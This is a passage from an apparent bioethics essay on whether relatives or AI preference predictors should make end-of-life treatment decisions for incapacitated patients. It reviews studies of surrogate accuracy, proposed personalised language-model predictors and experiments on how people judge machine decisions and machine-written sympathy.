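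The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026) raises a broader concern than skill. It is the founding document of a council on AI ethics that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, announced in February. The essay says that debates about jobs, bias and the speed of development are vital but miss the deepest questions, and that people should ask who they are and who they hope to become before asking what to do about AI. The council also expects the answers to vary in a pluralistic society. One daughter may hope to be someone who can make this decision for her father, while another would rather hold his hand and leave it to somebody else. If both are reasonable, the question is a better reason to let people keep such choices than to forbid them from handing the choices over.

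### Letting him go

Suppose the hospital applies its 80 per cent rule while the daughter sits beside her father. She can still grieve for him, remember him, apologise to him if she needs to, and write his eulogy. The constitutive claim is most secure for these acts, because a substitute would either leave them undone or leave her with a lesser version. But the only thing the hospital has taken from her is the decision to let him go.

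For some people, that decision is the last thing a child does for a parent. If a hospital took it from a daughter who wanted to make it, she would lose something that accuracy studies don't measure. The claim gives the hospital much less reason to make a daughter decide if she has thought about it and would rather not.

The constitutive claim does not cover everything around the decision. What her father would have wanted is largely a factual question, and he loses nothing if a program helps to answer it. The claim also has little force for a hospital manager dividing beds among strangers or a judge deciding a defendant's case, since neither has a personal relationship with those people to honour.

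Even for the daughter, the claim has a limit, because making the decision has special value for her but her father bears the risk of a mistake. He loses nothing if she would choose what the program would choose. But if she is much more likely than the program to misjudge his wishes, letting her decide may mean that he dies too soon or spends years in a state he would have refused.

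## How well relatives and machines predict what a patient would want

If the daughter knew what her father would have chosen, he would lose nothing by having her make the ventilator decision. For more than thirty years, researchers have measured how often relatives know what a patient would choose. They have only begun to measure whether a machine would predict it better.

### How researchers score a relative's guess

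In many countries, surrogates have to follow substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if he were still able to, and the moral claim that the surrogate should then make that decision.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the usual order of priority. Instructions the patient gave in advance come first. Without them, the surrogate infers the patient's wishes from his values and past choices. If those are also unknown, she chooses whatever would benefit him most. Many patients leave no instructions, and those who do often write something too vague for the case at hand, so surrogates frequently have to infer their wishes.

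Researchers test relatives' predictions with patients who can still speak, because nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a man in a coma. They describe a situation to the patient, ask what he would want, and separately ask his relative to predict his answer. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma on a breathing machine, and after a few months he is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops. The relative's accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the prediction matches the patient's answer.

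The standard figure, that surrogates are right about 68 per cent of the time, comes from Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies of this kind. Their later paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), gives the totals as 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than nine in ten scenarios concerned life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), a summary of the review on the palliative care blog Pallimed, puts the range across scenarios at roughly 58 to 70 per cent.

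Surprisingly, the review found that surrogates chosen by patients predicted no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint by default, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either. The second finding may be too pessimistic. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which collects studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent and includes two small studies in which discussion did seem to help. In one, with 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with markedly better predictions. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss his values with a researcher predicted better than those who had not. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than relatives.

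### Whether relatives do "no better than chance"

Some papers describe relatives' performance much more harshly. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, say that surrogates are wrong in a third to a half of cases. The upper figure is the same error rate as tossing a coin over a yes-or-no question. Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, use the phrase "no better than chance", but they apply it to estranged family, friends and surrogates appointed by a court. The phrase is false of relatives in general if "chance" means a coin toss, because 68 per cent is well above 50.

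The phrase can also be right in a statistical sense. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a separate study with the same main title as the review, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department and the companions they named as surrogates. Each pair considered four choices about an imagined stroke. Overall agreement was 76.5 per cent. The researchers also calculated kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often patients and surrogates each gave each answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's counts, shows the score of someone who always named the patients' more common answer.

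| Choice about a stroke | Surrogates who matched the patient | Kappa | Always naming the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| Drug or a trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 49% | −0.02 | 58% |

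In the first scenario, 195 of the 200 patients and 195 of the 200 surrogates chose the drug. Strangers answering at those rates would agree 95 per cent of the time, so a score of 96 per cent produces a very low kappa. Bryant and colleagues call this the "kappa paradox" and think that kappa understates the agreement in their study. A second statistic, which is less affected by lopsided answers, showed fairly good to excellent agreement in the first three scenarios. In the fourth, where the complicated trial design may have confused people, the surrogates did no better than chance.

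In all four scenarios, as the last column shows, guessing the more common answer for every patient would have been more accurate than relying on the people the patients had chosen. This comparison is slightly unfair to relatives, because nobody knew the more common answer until the patients had given theirs. The patients were also fairly young, and half the questions were about joining research. Still, the study suggests that a relative can predict well by sharing common opinions about medical treatment, without knowing anything special about the patient. If so, a survey might replace much of what relatives contribute.

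### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz and colleagues tested this idea in 2007 with a rule that used only the patient's prognosis. Polls had shown that most Americans would refuse life-saving treatment if it left them permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate, and that many would want it if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of a state of health they found acceptable. The rule therefore predicted that a patient would want treatment if he had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. Where a scenario gave no figures, the researchers went by whether it described the prognosis in positive or negative terms.

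They applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies that reported both how many patients wanted treatment and how many surrogates guessed correctly. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than the relatives' 68 per cent, probably because the selected scenarios were easier and involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. *Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies, also found that relatives predict better in extreme scenarios. Because accuracy depends on the scenarios used, it would be wrong to compare the rule's 78.5 per cent with the 68 per cent that relatives scored on a harder set.

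In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal for a preference predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. A hospital could enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and get the probability that he would want a given treatment.

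Rid and Wendler suggested that the result could be used as a discussion aid, as a "weak default" that doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or as a "strong default" that they follow unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The first use is assistance, but either default can turn into delegation.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues reported the first test of a machine-learning predictor, comparing several techniques on the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of ageing. The model's mean accuracy was 70.6 per cent, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026). Starke and colleagues judged this to be as good as, or better than, typical estimates for human surrogates in earlier literature.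 But those surrogates were other people's relatives answering other questions, so the test does not show that the model would predict better than the participants' own families. The difference of 2.6 percentage points from the 2006 review could easily come from the different questions.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

Many critics thought that even an accurate predictor of this kind would fail to respect the patient, because it would treat him as other people wanted to be treated. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, have therefore proposed a personalised version. They would take a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about his values. Its output would then resemble what he would have written, and doctors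 or relatives could ask it about treatment.

The invented hospital's program, which draws on the father's old messages, is closest to this version. No one has yet tested such a program against patients' wishes. Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they were still working on a detailed prototype. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, found no functional system for clinical use. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, reports that no hospital has deployed one.

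The case for expecting it to work rests on related experiments. Earp and colleagues emphasise one in which researchers gave language models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer a social survey as each person would. The models matched the participants' answers about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues remark that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the models' figure is relative to the participants' own consistency, while surrogates are scored on the share of answers they predict correctly. If participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, a model at 85 per cent of that level would match 68 per cent of them, which is the relatives' score in the 2006 review. The survey was also about social attitudes and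 had no questions about whether someone would want a ventilator.

Evidence from medicine is weaker. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that language models can predict patients' average choices with about 70 per cent accuracy, but that it is unclear whether they can predict how individuals differ. Balch and colleagues reviewed 68 studies in which machine learning predicted how patients would rate their own pain, function or quality of life after treatment, mostly orthopaedic surgery. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best models averaged 0.78. Patients' own earlier ratings were usually among the most useful predictors, which gives some support to personalisation. But predicting how someone will rate a new knee is very different from predicting whether they would rather die than live on life support.

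### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) could not do its job even if someone built it. If the patient's messages contain his views on the treatment, the family should read those messages, because a model fine-tuned on them discards the date, the recipient and whether he was joking. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from its general training, and the family gets other people's preferences in the patient's style. Nobody can tell from the output whether the preferences are the patient's own.

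Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Alice spent most of her life in a church that regards withdrawing life support in such cases as a sin, and she often expressed that view to her family and online. Recently she had told a close friend that she had doubts, while telling her family what they expected to hear. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the opinion that appears most often, and so to give the answer Alice had begun to doubt.

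Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find everything Alice wrote that bears on the decision, sort it into statements for and against treatment, and show each one word for word with its date and source. The family and doctors would then decide. Marchegiani admits that this is worse for privacy, since a search for someone's views on life support could also reveal an affair.

Earp and colleagues had already answered some of these objections when other critics raised them. They regard the model's tendency to fall back on general patterns as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning affects the model. They also think a prediction can be useful without an explanation, because it helps to know whether Grandpa would want treatment even if nobody knows why. Above all, they insist on comparing the predictor with actual relatives, who are often wrong,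 rather than with perfect accuracy. They repeatedly borrow another commentator's line, "let's build them and find out", to answer doubts about accuracy.

One of their examples unintentionally supports Marchegiani's argument. They imagine a predictor that justifies its output by citing a 1990 email in which a man named John said he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. This is excellent evidence if the email exists, but language models sometimes invent sources. A tool that showed the family the email itself would give them the same reason and let them check it.

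The other half of the dilemma is weaker. Marchegiani counts evidence as individual only if it directly expresses the patient's beliefs or commitments, but much of what we know about people is less direct. The daughter's father may never have mentioned ventilators, but he may have put off two operations, hated being helped with his coat, and visited a paralysed friend every week for years. None of these facts settles what he would want, and some of them conflict. A model might combine hundreds of such facts better than a person could. Marchegiani could object that the model would be relying on how such traits go together in other people, but so would the daughter, because inferring a man's wishes from his habits requires some knowledge of what such habits usually mean.

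Marchegiani accepts that a model might predict correctly without direct evidence, but she objects that its prediction would then rest on the wrong grounds. This matters a great deal if respect for a patient requires relying on his own reasons, but someone who holds only the outcome claim will accept an accurate prediction on any grounds. Her argument against hiding the grounds is stronger because it holds on either view. A family that mistakes a general pattern for the father's own opinion will trust it too much and may ignore better evidence.

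Her search tool also needs testing, because relatives would still have to interpret what it found, and the 2006 review gives some reason to doubt that more information makes them more accurate. A hospital could use both tools, showing the daughter her father's messages alongside a prediction and telling her how much the prediction relied on those messages.

### Changing minds and missing patients

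In all these tests, the correct answer is what a person says they would want in an imagined illness, but people often change their minds when the illness is real. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made the news in 2008. Following a prediction that matched her refusal would have meant letting her die, but she later accepted the transplant and at eighteen said she was glad she had changed her mind.

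Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70 per cent of preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. If that is typical, a patient's own years-old statement may be hardly more reliable than his wife's guess today. Ahmad calls the mistake of relying on outdated preferences the "frozen self", and recommends dating each statement and updating the system as the patient's views change. Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor could include messages from the last few weeks, when a relative may not have seen the patient. Even an updated system would lack any views the patient would have formed once on a ventilator.

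Wilkinson and colleagues also describe a circularity in testing predictors. If people are poor judges of what they would want in situations they have never faced, researchers cannot establish that a predictor is right by comparing it with those same judgements. One remedy they discuss is to study how people's views changed when they became ill, and use this to model how a similar patient's views might change. In the meantime, comparing relatives and machines on the same questions is still informative, because both are measured against the same imperfect standard.

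Earp and colleagues think a predictor should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if he would have chosen differently out of fear. A man who wanted to live but was terrified of needles should still get his drip. This seems right, but it makes a correct prediction harder to define, and a test that scores predictions against people's stated choices would count the drip as an error.

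Errors can also fall mainly on certain people. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicts refusal in such cases is right about three people in four and wrong about everyone else. Relatives make mistakes too, but a devout man's wife may know that he belongs to the minority.

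Better data would help a predictor find these people, but existing medical records could skew its predictions. Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which tell staff not to restart the heart. The gap reflects both mistrust of hospitals and differences in belief. A model trained on these records would reproduce the pattern without distinguishing between those causes. If its developers forced it to recommend such orders equally often for every group, they might erase a real difference in what people want. Only six of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed explicitly considered fairness or ways to reduce bias.

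### What a human decision would have to be worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the difference in accuracy. Let *h* be the probability that the relative decides as the patient would have wished, and *m* the probability that the machine does. Let *V* be the value of treating him as he would have wished, and *K* the additional value, if any, of a person having decided. When the relative decides, the expected value is *hV + K*, since *K* is there whether or not she is right. When the machine decides, it is *mV*. Keeping the human is therefore better when

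*K > (m − h)V*

If *h* is 0.68, as in the 2006 review, and a future machine reaches 0.75, then among 1,000 patients relatives would decide correctly for 680 and the machine for 750, which is 70 more. Anyone who still wanted relatives to decide would have to think that *K* exceeded 7 per cent of *V*, meaning that about fourteen human decisions were worth one patient getting the treatment he would have wanted.

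On the evidence so far, leaving the decision to relatives loses much less accuracy. If the Swiss model's 70.6 per cent could fairly be compared with the relatives' 68, *K* would need to exceed 2.6 per cent of *V* for the decision to stay with them. In the 2007 test, where the rule and the surrogates faced the same scenarios, the difference was a tenth of a percentage point, so almost any value in a human decision would justify keeping it. At present the outcome claim gives hospitals very little reason to take these decisions away from relatives. It could give them a strong reason if someone built a predictor that was right 85 per cent of the time.

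The figure of 70 is a net gain. If the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the relatives' mistakes, a hospital that switched to the machine would correctly predict the wishes of 240 patients whose relatives had been wrong, but would fail 170 patients whose relatives had understood them.

The calculation also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Ahmad argues that wrongly withholding resuscitation is worse than wrongly providing it, because someone can still review the second mistake. Suppose relatives wrongly stop treatment in 80 cases and wrongly continue it in 240, while the machine wrongly stops it in 150 and wrongly continues it in 100. The machine makes 70 fewer mistakes, but if stopping wrongly is three times as bad as continuing wrongly, the relatives' mistakes add up to 480 units of harm and the machine's to 550. Some patients would reverse the weights because they fear years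 of unwanted treatment more than an early death. A hospital would need to know how many mistakes of each kind a predictor makes before judging it better.

### The relative who sees the prediction

Assistance could keep *K* and raise *h* at the same time, but whether it does depends on what the relative does when she disagrees with the machine. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so overruling the machine improves accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. In the example with unrelated mistakes, relatives and machine disagree on 410 of the 1,000 patients, and the relatives are right on only 170 of those. If they overruled the machine every time, they would be right no more often than without it.

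A relative who overrules the machine only when she has a specific reason could do better than either. Suppose relatives overrule it in just 100 cases, when they remember something specific that the machine had no data on, and are right in 60 of them. The machine would have been right in the other 40, so the total of correct predictions rises from 750 to 770. This is the best argument for showing the daughter the figure of 85 per cent and letting her decide. She has an excellent reason to overrule the machine if her father once told her, after his own mother's death, that he would want every possible day, and a much weaker one if she has only a vague feeling that he was a fighter.

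Some critics expect relatives to defer to a machine's prediction. Earp and colleagues report the worry that a number will feel like the answer, and that a relative who disagrees will feel she has to prove her case. They reply that doctors already expect families to give reasons, and that a family could choose not to see the prediction. They add that disagreeing with it might reveal that a relative is acting on her own needs. They concede that this might also add to her distress, and that only testing will show which effect is larger.

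The formula shows what deference costs. Let *d* be the proportion of cases in which the relative simply adopts the machine's output, and let *g* be her accuracy in the others, where she thinks the matter through with the output in front of her. The advantage of this arrangement over full delegation is

*(1 − d)[K − (m − g)V]*

If she defers nine times in ten, only a tenth of *K* is left. If she always defers, *d* is 1 and the expression is zero. The decisions are then as accurate as the machine's, but no person has made them, even though she signs them. All of *K* remains, however, if a daughter considers her father's life and reaches the same conclusion as the program. The hospital could make this more likely by asking for her view before showing her the program's prediction, as a court might do with a judge.

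### Refusing the common scale

Someone who holds the constitutive claim strictly will refuse to give *K* a number, because any number implies that the daughter should give up the decision if the program were sufficiently better than she was. If *K* were worth a tenth of *V*, for example, she ought to give it up once the program was more than ten percentage points better. On the strict view, this misunderstands the nature of her decision. Parents do not keep their children on condition that no other couple would raise them 10 per cent better, and a father who calculated how much better another couple would have to be would misunderstand what it is to be a parent.

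Even a supporter of the outcome claim could accept a simpler objection to the formula. Much of *K* benefits the daughter, while *V* belongs to her father. Adding them allows her gain to make up for his loss, which substituted judgement exists partly to prevent.

But a hospital that leaves decisions to relatives still accepts the extra mistakes about those 70 patients, whether or not anyone sets a value for *K*. The comparison with parents also has a limit, since a court will remove a child from parents who are bad enough. Most people who hold the strict view would presumably want something similar here, such as a rule that a relative decides unless she is clearly ignoring what the patient wanted. Accuracy would then serve as a minimum standard, but the decision would not automatically go to whoever predicts best.

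### Whether a relative's authority rests on prediction

The parents' example raises a doubt about comparing relatives and machines by how well they predict. If relatives had authority because they predicted well, an old friend who was right about the patient's wishes 80 per cent of the time would replace a wife who was right 65 per cent of the time, and no one proposes this. Most American states rank decision-makers by their relationship to the patient, and do not require a spouse to know the patient's mind better than a brother lower on the list.

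When the patient has named his surrogate, her authority fairly clearly comes from that appointment. Funer and Hempeler cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that an advance directive is an act and not merely evidence of what someone prefers. The same is true of appointing a surrogate. Her authority therefore stands even though the 2006 review found that appointed surrogates predict no better than others. Compare a trustee, who has to manage money for the beneficiary's good. If a cheap index fund would earn more than she does, she has a duty to consider investing in it, but she remains the trustee. Likewise, if a predictor were accurate, the daughter could be obliged to look at its output and to have a reason for departing from it, but the hospital would not gain a right to bypass her.

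Under this argument, a patient could also appoint the machine. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive whether they wanted a surrogate or a population-based prediction to determine their treatment. If the father had chosen the program, a daughter who insisted on deciding would be overriding the kind of choice that might otherwise have given her authority. Most patients would apparently rather leave the decision to their loved ones, according to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*.

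Some ethicists propose that a surrogate's main task should be to describe the patient's interests and values rather than predict his choices. Doctors would then recommend a treatment. A daughter could report that her father hated being helped with his coat, without having to guess whether he would want a ventilator. But the doctors would still have to infer the right treatment from his values, and doctors have predicted patients' choices even less accurately than relatives have.

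Evidence about accuracy does more to weaken a relative's claim to decide when the relative has the role only by default, as in the invented case, where the father appointed nobody. One justification for asking his daughter is that she is close to him and the loss is hers too, which is true however well she predicts his wishes. Another is that families know patients best, but this is weaker than it looks, because a rule based on opinion polls has predicted patients' wishes as accurately as families have. If the law relied only on the second justification, a sufficiently accurate predictor would remove the reason for asking her.

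The case for the machine is strongest when a patient has no family or friends. A court may then appoint a surrogate who has never met the patient and whose guesses may be no better than chance. If *h* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.7, using the predictor would get 200 more patients in every thousand the treatment they would have wanted. The surrogate could still take responsibility for the decision and sit with the patient, but has no relationship with the patient to honour and no memories that might justify overruling the prediction.

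## Experiments on machine decisions and machine sympathy

In February 2023, students at Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, received an email about a shooting at Michigan State University that had killed three students and injured five. The college's Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion urged them to look after one another. Small print described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a student, whose sister attended Michigan State, calling this "disgusting". Another student found the message hard to take seriously because the sender had not taken the time to express any feelings. The office apologised the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reports that two deans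 who had signed the email stepped back from their work at the office during an investigation.

The office wrote in its apology that it still believed in the email's message of inclusivity, so it attributed the mistake entirely to how it had produced the text. But the text was also poor. It mentioned Peabody once and referred to several shootings in Michigan when there had been only one. A third student thought that universities' statements about such events never meant much anyway. Reactions to a single message can't show whether the anger came from the footnote, the bland email or older resentments. An experimenter could find out by sending some students the same email without the footnote, and others a better email with it.

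Psychologists have run experiments on machine sympathy, and related ones on machine decisions. Studies of accuracy compare the results that machines and relatives achieve, but these experiments can hold the result constant and change only who or what produced it. The outcome claim and the constitutive claim disagree about such cases.

### Accepting a machine as the decider

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about a decision assigned to either a person or a computer, then rated from 1 to 5 whether that decider should make such decisions. The table gives five of the comparisons. Its last column is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call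 0.8 a large effect.

| Decision, and what participants learned of the result | People recruited | Average for the human | Average for the computer | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving; no result given | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole; no result given | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that missed a terrorist and killed four children | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
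| Risky surgery on a child, who died | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovered | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

In the surgery scenario, a car has hit a boy, who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer has to decide. People might object to machines making such decisions only because they expect them to do worse, so Bigman and Gray told participants how the operation turned out. Participants still rated the computer lower than the doctor when the boy recovered, so Bigman and Gray concluded that the aversion does not depend on bad outcomes.

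That conclusion goes a little too far. One success does not show that a decision-maker is good, and Jason had a 95 per cent chance of surviving the operation whoever chose it. A participant who thought HealthComp would do worse over a hundred such children could rate it lower without contradiction, even after Jason's operation succeeded.

Participants also rated how well each decider could think and feel. In the parole study, the computer averaged 1.20 out of 5 for its capacity to feel, and the human committee 3.70. Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one difference goes along with another, to see whether these ratings accounted for the aversion. Doubts about thinking and doubts about feeling each accounted for part of it in the cases of parole, the failed surgery and the failed drone strike. When Jason recovered, only doubts about thinking did. This exception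 complicates any claim that public opinion supports the philosophical argument that a machine must feel in order to judge.

Mediation analysis also can't show whether people objected to computers deciding because they rated computers' minds lower, or rated them lower because they already objected. Bigman and Gray avoided this problem in another experiment by telling 485 people about a human decider, a colonel ordering a drone strike, and varying how able he was to think and feel. The colonel scored 3.24 for acceptability when he had a high capacity for feeling and 2.76 when he had a low one. So people hold a lack of feeling against even a human decider, but the effect was much smaller than most of the gaps between humans and computers.

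### Three attempted remedies

Bigman and Gray tried to reduce the aversion by giving the computer a smaller role, apparent feelings or greater expertise. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 picked the smaller role, in which Dr Jones decided with advice from HealthComp, 32 picked Dr Jones alone, and 4 picked HealthComp.

Giving a machine apparent feelings did not make it clearly more acceptable. Another 240 people listened to HealthComp introduce itself, either in a flat voice as a machine without emotions or in an expressive voice as a machine with them. Listeners gave the expressive version a higher average rating for ability to feel, though still a low one (1.95, against 1.14 for the flat version). They rated it only slightly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine that seems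 to feel is also unnerving, and that this cancelled any benefit.

Expertise helped only when people could compare the two deciders directly. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose between Dr Jones and HealthComp. When both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. But when they recruited 482 other people and had each rate only one decider, a higher success rate made no significant difference, and the doctor scored 2.94 to the computer's 2.49. (The paper prints an effect size of 0.34 for this last gap, but its own test statistic implies about 0.03, which is small.)

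The direct choice shows roughly how much accuracy people will give up for a human decision. In the earlier notation for relatives and predictors, *m − h* was zero for the first group and 0.20 for the second. Nearly everyone in the first group gave *K* a positive value, though with accuracy equal, even a very slight preference would settle the choice. In the second group, 72 per cent gave *K* less than a fifth of the value of *V*. The other 28 per cent may have valued a human decision more highly, refused to trade it against accuracy at all, or disbelieved the figures. Both groups were choosing who should decide for an invented boy with no relative at the bedside, so we can learn little from their answers about what it is worth for a daughter to decide about her own father.

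These experiments are also old. In 2018, participants had to imagine a machine decider from a few sentences and, in the parole study, a picture of a supercomputer, so it is not surprising that they doubted it could think. Bigman and Gray did not test non-moral decisions, and they admit that people might dislike machines making those too. They also mention an ambiguous medical study, included in the supplementary materials, in which people often chose the machine.

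Later research concerns advice more than decisions. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) cites studies in which people were averse to AI advice about moral dilemmas, relationships and social issues. The title of one of these studies, by Böhm and colleagues (2023), suggests a milder finding, that people devalued the AI's competence "but not its advice".

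In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This is compatible with an aversion to machines making decisions, because people can admire advice without wanting its author to decide for them, for example about a parent's ventilator.

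### Separating the words from the source

A message of sympathy may carry a label that tells the reader who wrote it. If researchers compare human messages with machine messages and label them all truthfully, the author and the label change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Suppose that readers rate the machine's words 0.6 points higher under either label, but rate any message 0.6 points lower when it is labelled "AI". The two effects would cancel, and the truthfully labelled messages would receive equal ratings.

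| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| A machine wrote it | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores here depend on both the quality of the words and the value that readers place on the source. These two effects cancel out, so researchers who used only true labels would see two scores of 4.0 and wrongly conclude that it made no difference whether sympathy came from a person or a machine. A design that crosses author with label fills all four cells, so researchers can measure the first effect by comparing the rows and the second by comparing the columns. The disadvantage is that two of the four cells need false labels, so researchers have to lie to some participants.

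In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who people believed wrote it. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI. Some replies were falsely labelled, according to the science news site Labroots (2024). The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were true, people felt about equally heard by either source.

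Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, used a different design, with labels that were either true or absent. Across four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from ChatGPT, and rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, 54 people saw no labels and rated ChatGPT's replies higher than those of ordinary people selected for their compassionate writing (*d* = 0.73). In the third, 247 people compared ChatGPT with volunteers from Toronto crisis lines. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's replies 0.83 points higher and preferred them 74 per cent of the time. With labels, the figures were 0.38 points and 62 per cent.

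The labels therefore removed about half of ChatGPT's lead. Because the labels were always accurate, the experiment cannot show how much of that loss came from raters marking the machine down and how much from their marking the humans up. It also sets a lower standard for human sympathy than the paper's title suggests. Only five crisis volunteers took part, and they were trained to help people by telephone, whereas here they typed replies to people they would never speak to. In a supplementary comparison, raters found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected ordinary writers. The raters were also judging replies meant to comfort someone else.

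Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, nine studies with 6,282 people, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants received replies about emotional situations of their own. An AI wrote every reply, and the experiments varied only whether the reply was labelled as human or AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive if they believed a human had written them, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held for replies of different lengths, after different delays and with different language models, so it probably does not depend on one system. The design isolates the effect of the believed source, but it cannot show whether people write better or worse replies than machines.

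*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar comparison, in which 1,050 people rated medical advice as more empathic when it was labelled "human" than when it was labelled "AI" (*d* = 0.27). The effect is small, and much smaller than most of those in Bigman and Gray's studies of human and machine decision-makers. The label "human + AI" lowered the rating as much as "AI" alone.

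That last result suggests that people may not be reassured to learn that a machine only assisted a person. The readers gave a doctor with a machine's help no more credit for empathy than a machine by itself. Similarly, one Vanderbilt student said that the email felt wrong whether ChatGPT had supplied a single word or all of them. But 64 of Bigman and Gray's 100 participants wanted Dr Jones to take the computer's advice, so people may welcome a machine's help with a decision more than its help with a message.

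### Whether to hide the machine

These results are a problem for the simplest form of the outcome claim. If an AI writes more comforting letters, and people find them most comforting when they believe a human wrote them, the best results come from having a machine write the letters and lying about it. Vanderbilt could probably have done this. The Vanderbilt Hustler notes that OpenAI's own detection tool at the time caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text, so few students would have known about ChatGPT if the office had left out the footnote. Sandel's objection to the bought wedding toast applies here too, because the letter works only as long as its reader is mistaken about who wrote it.

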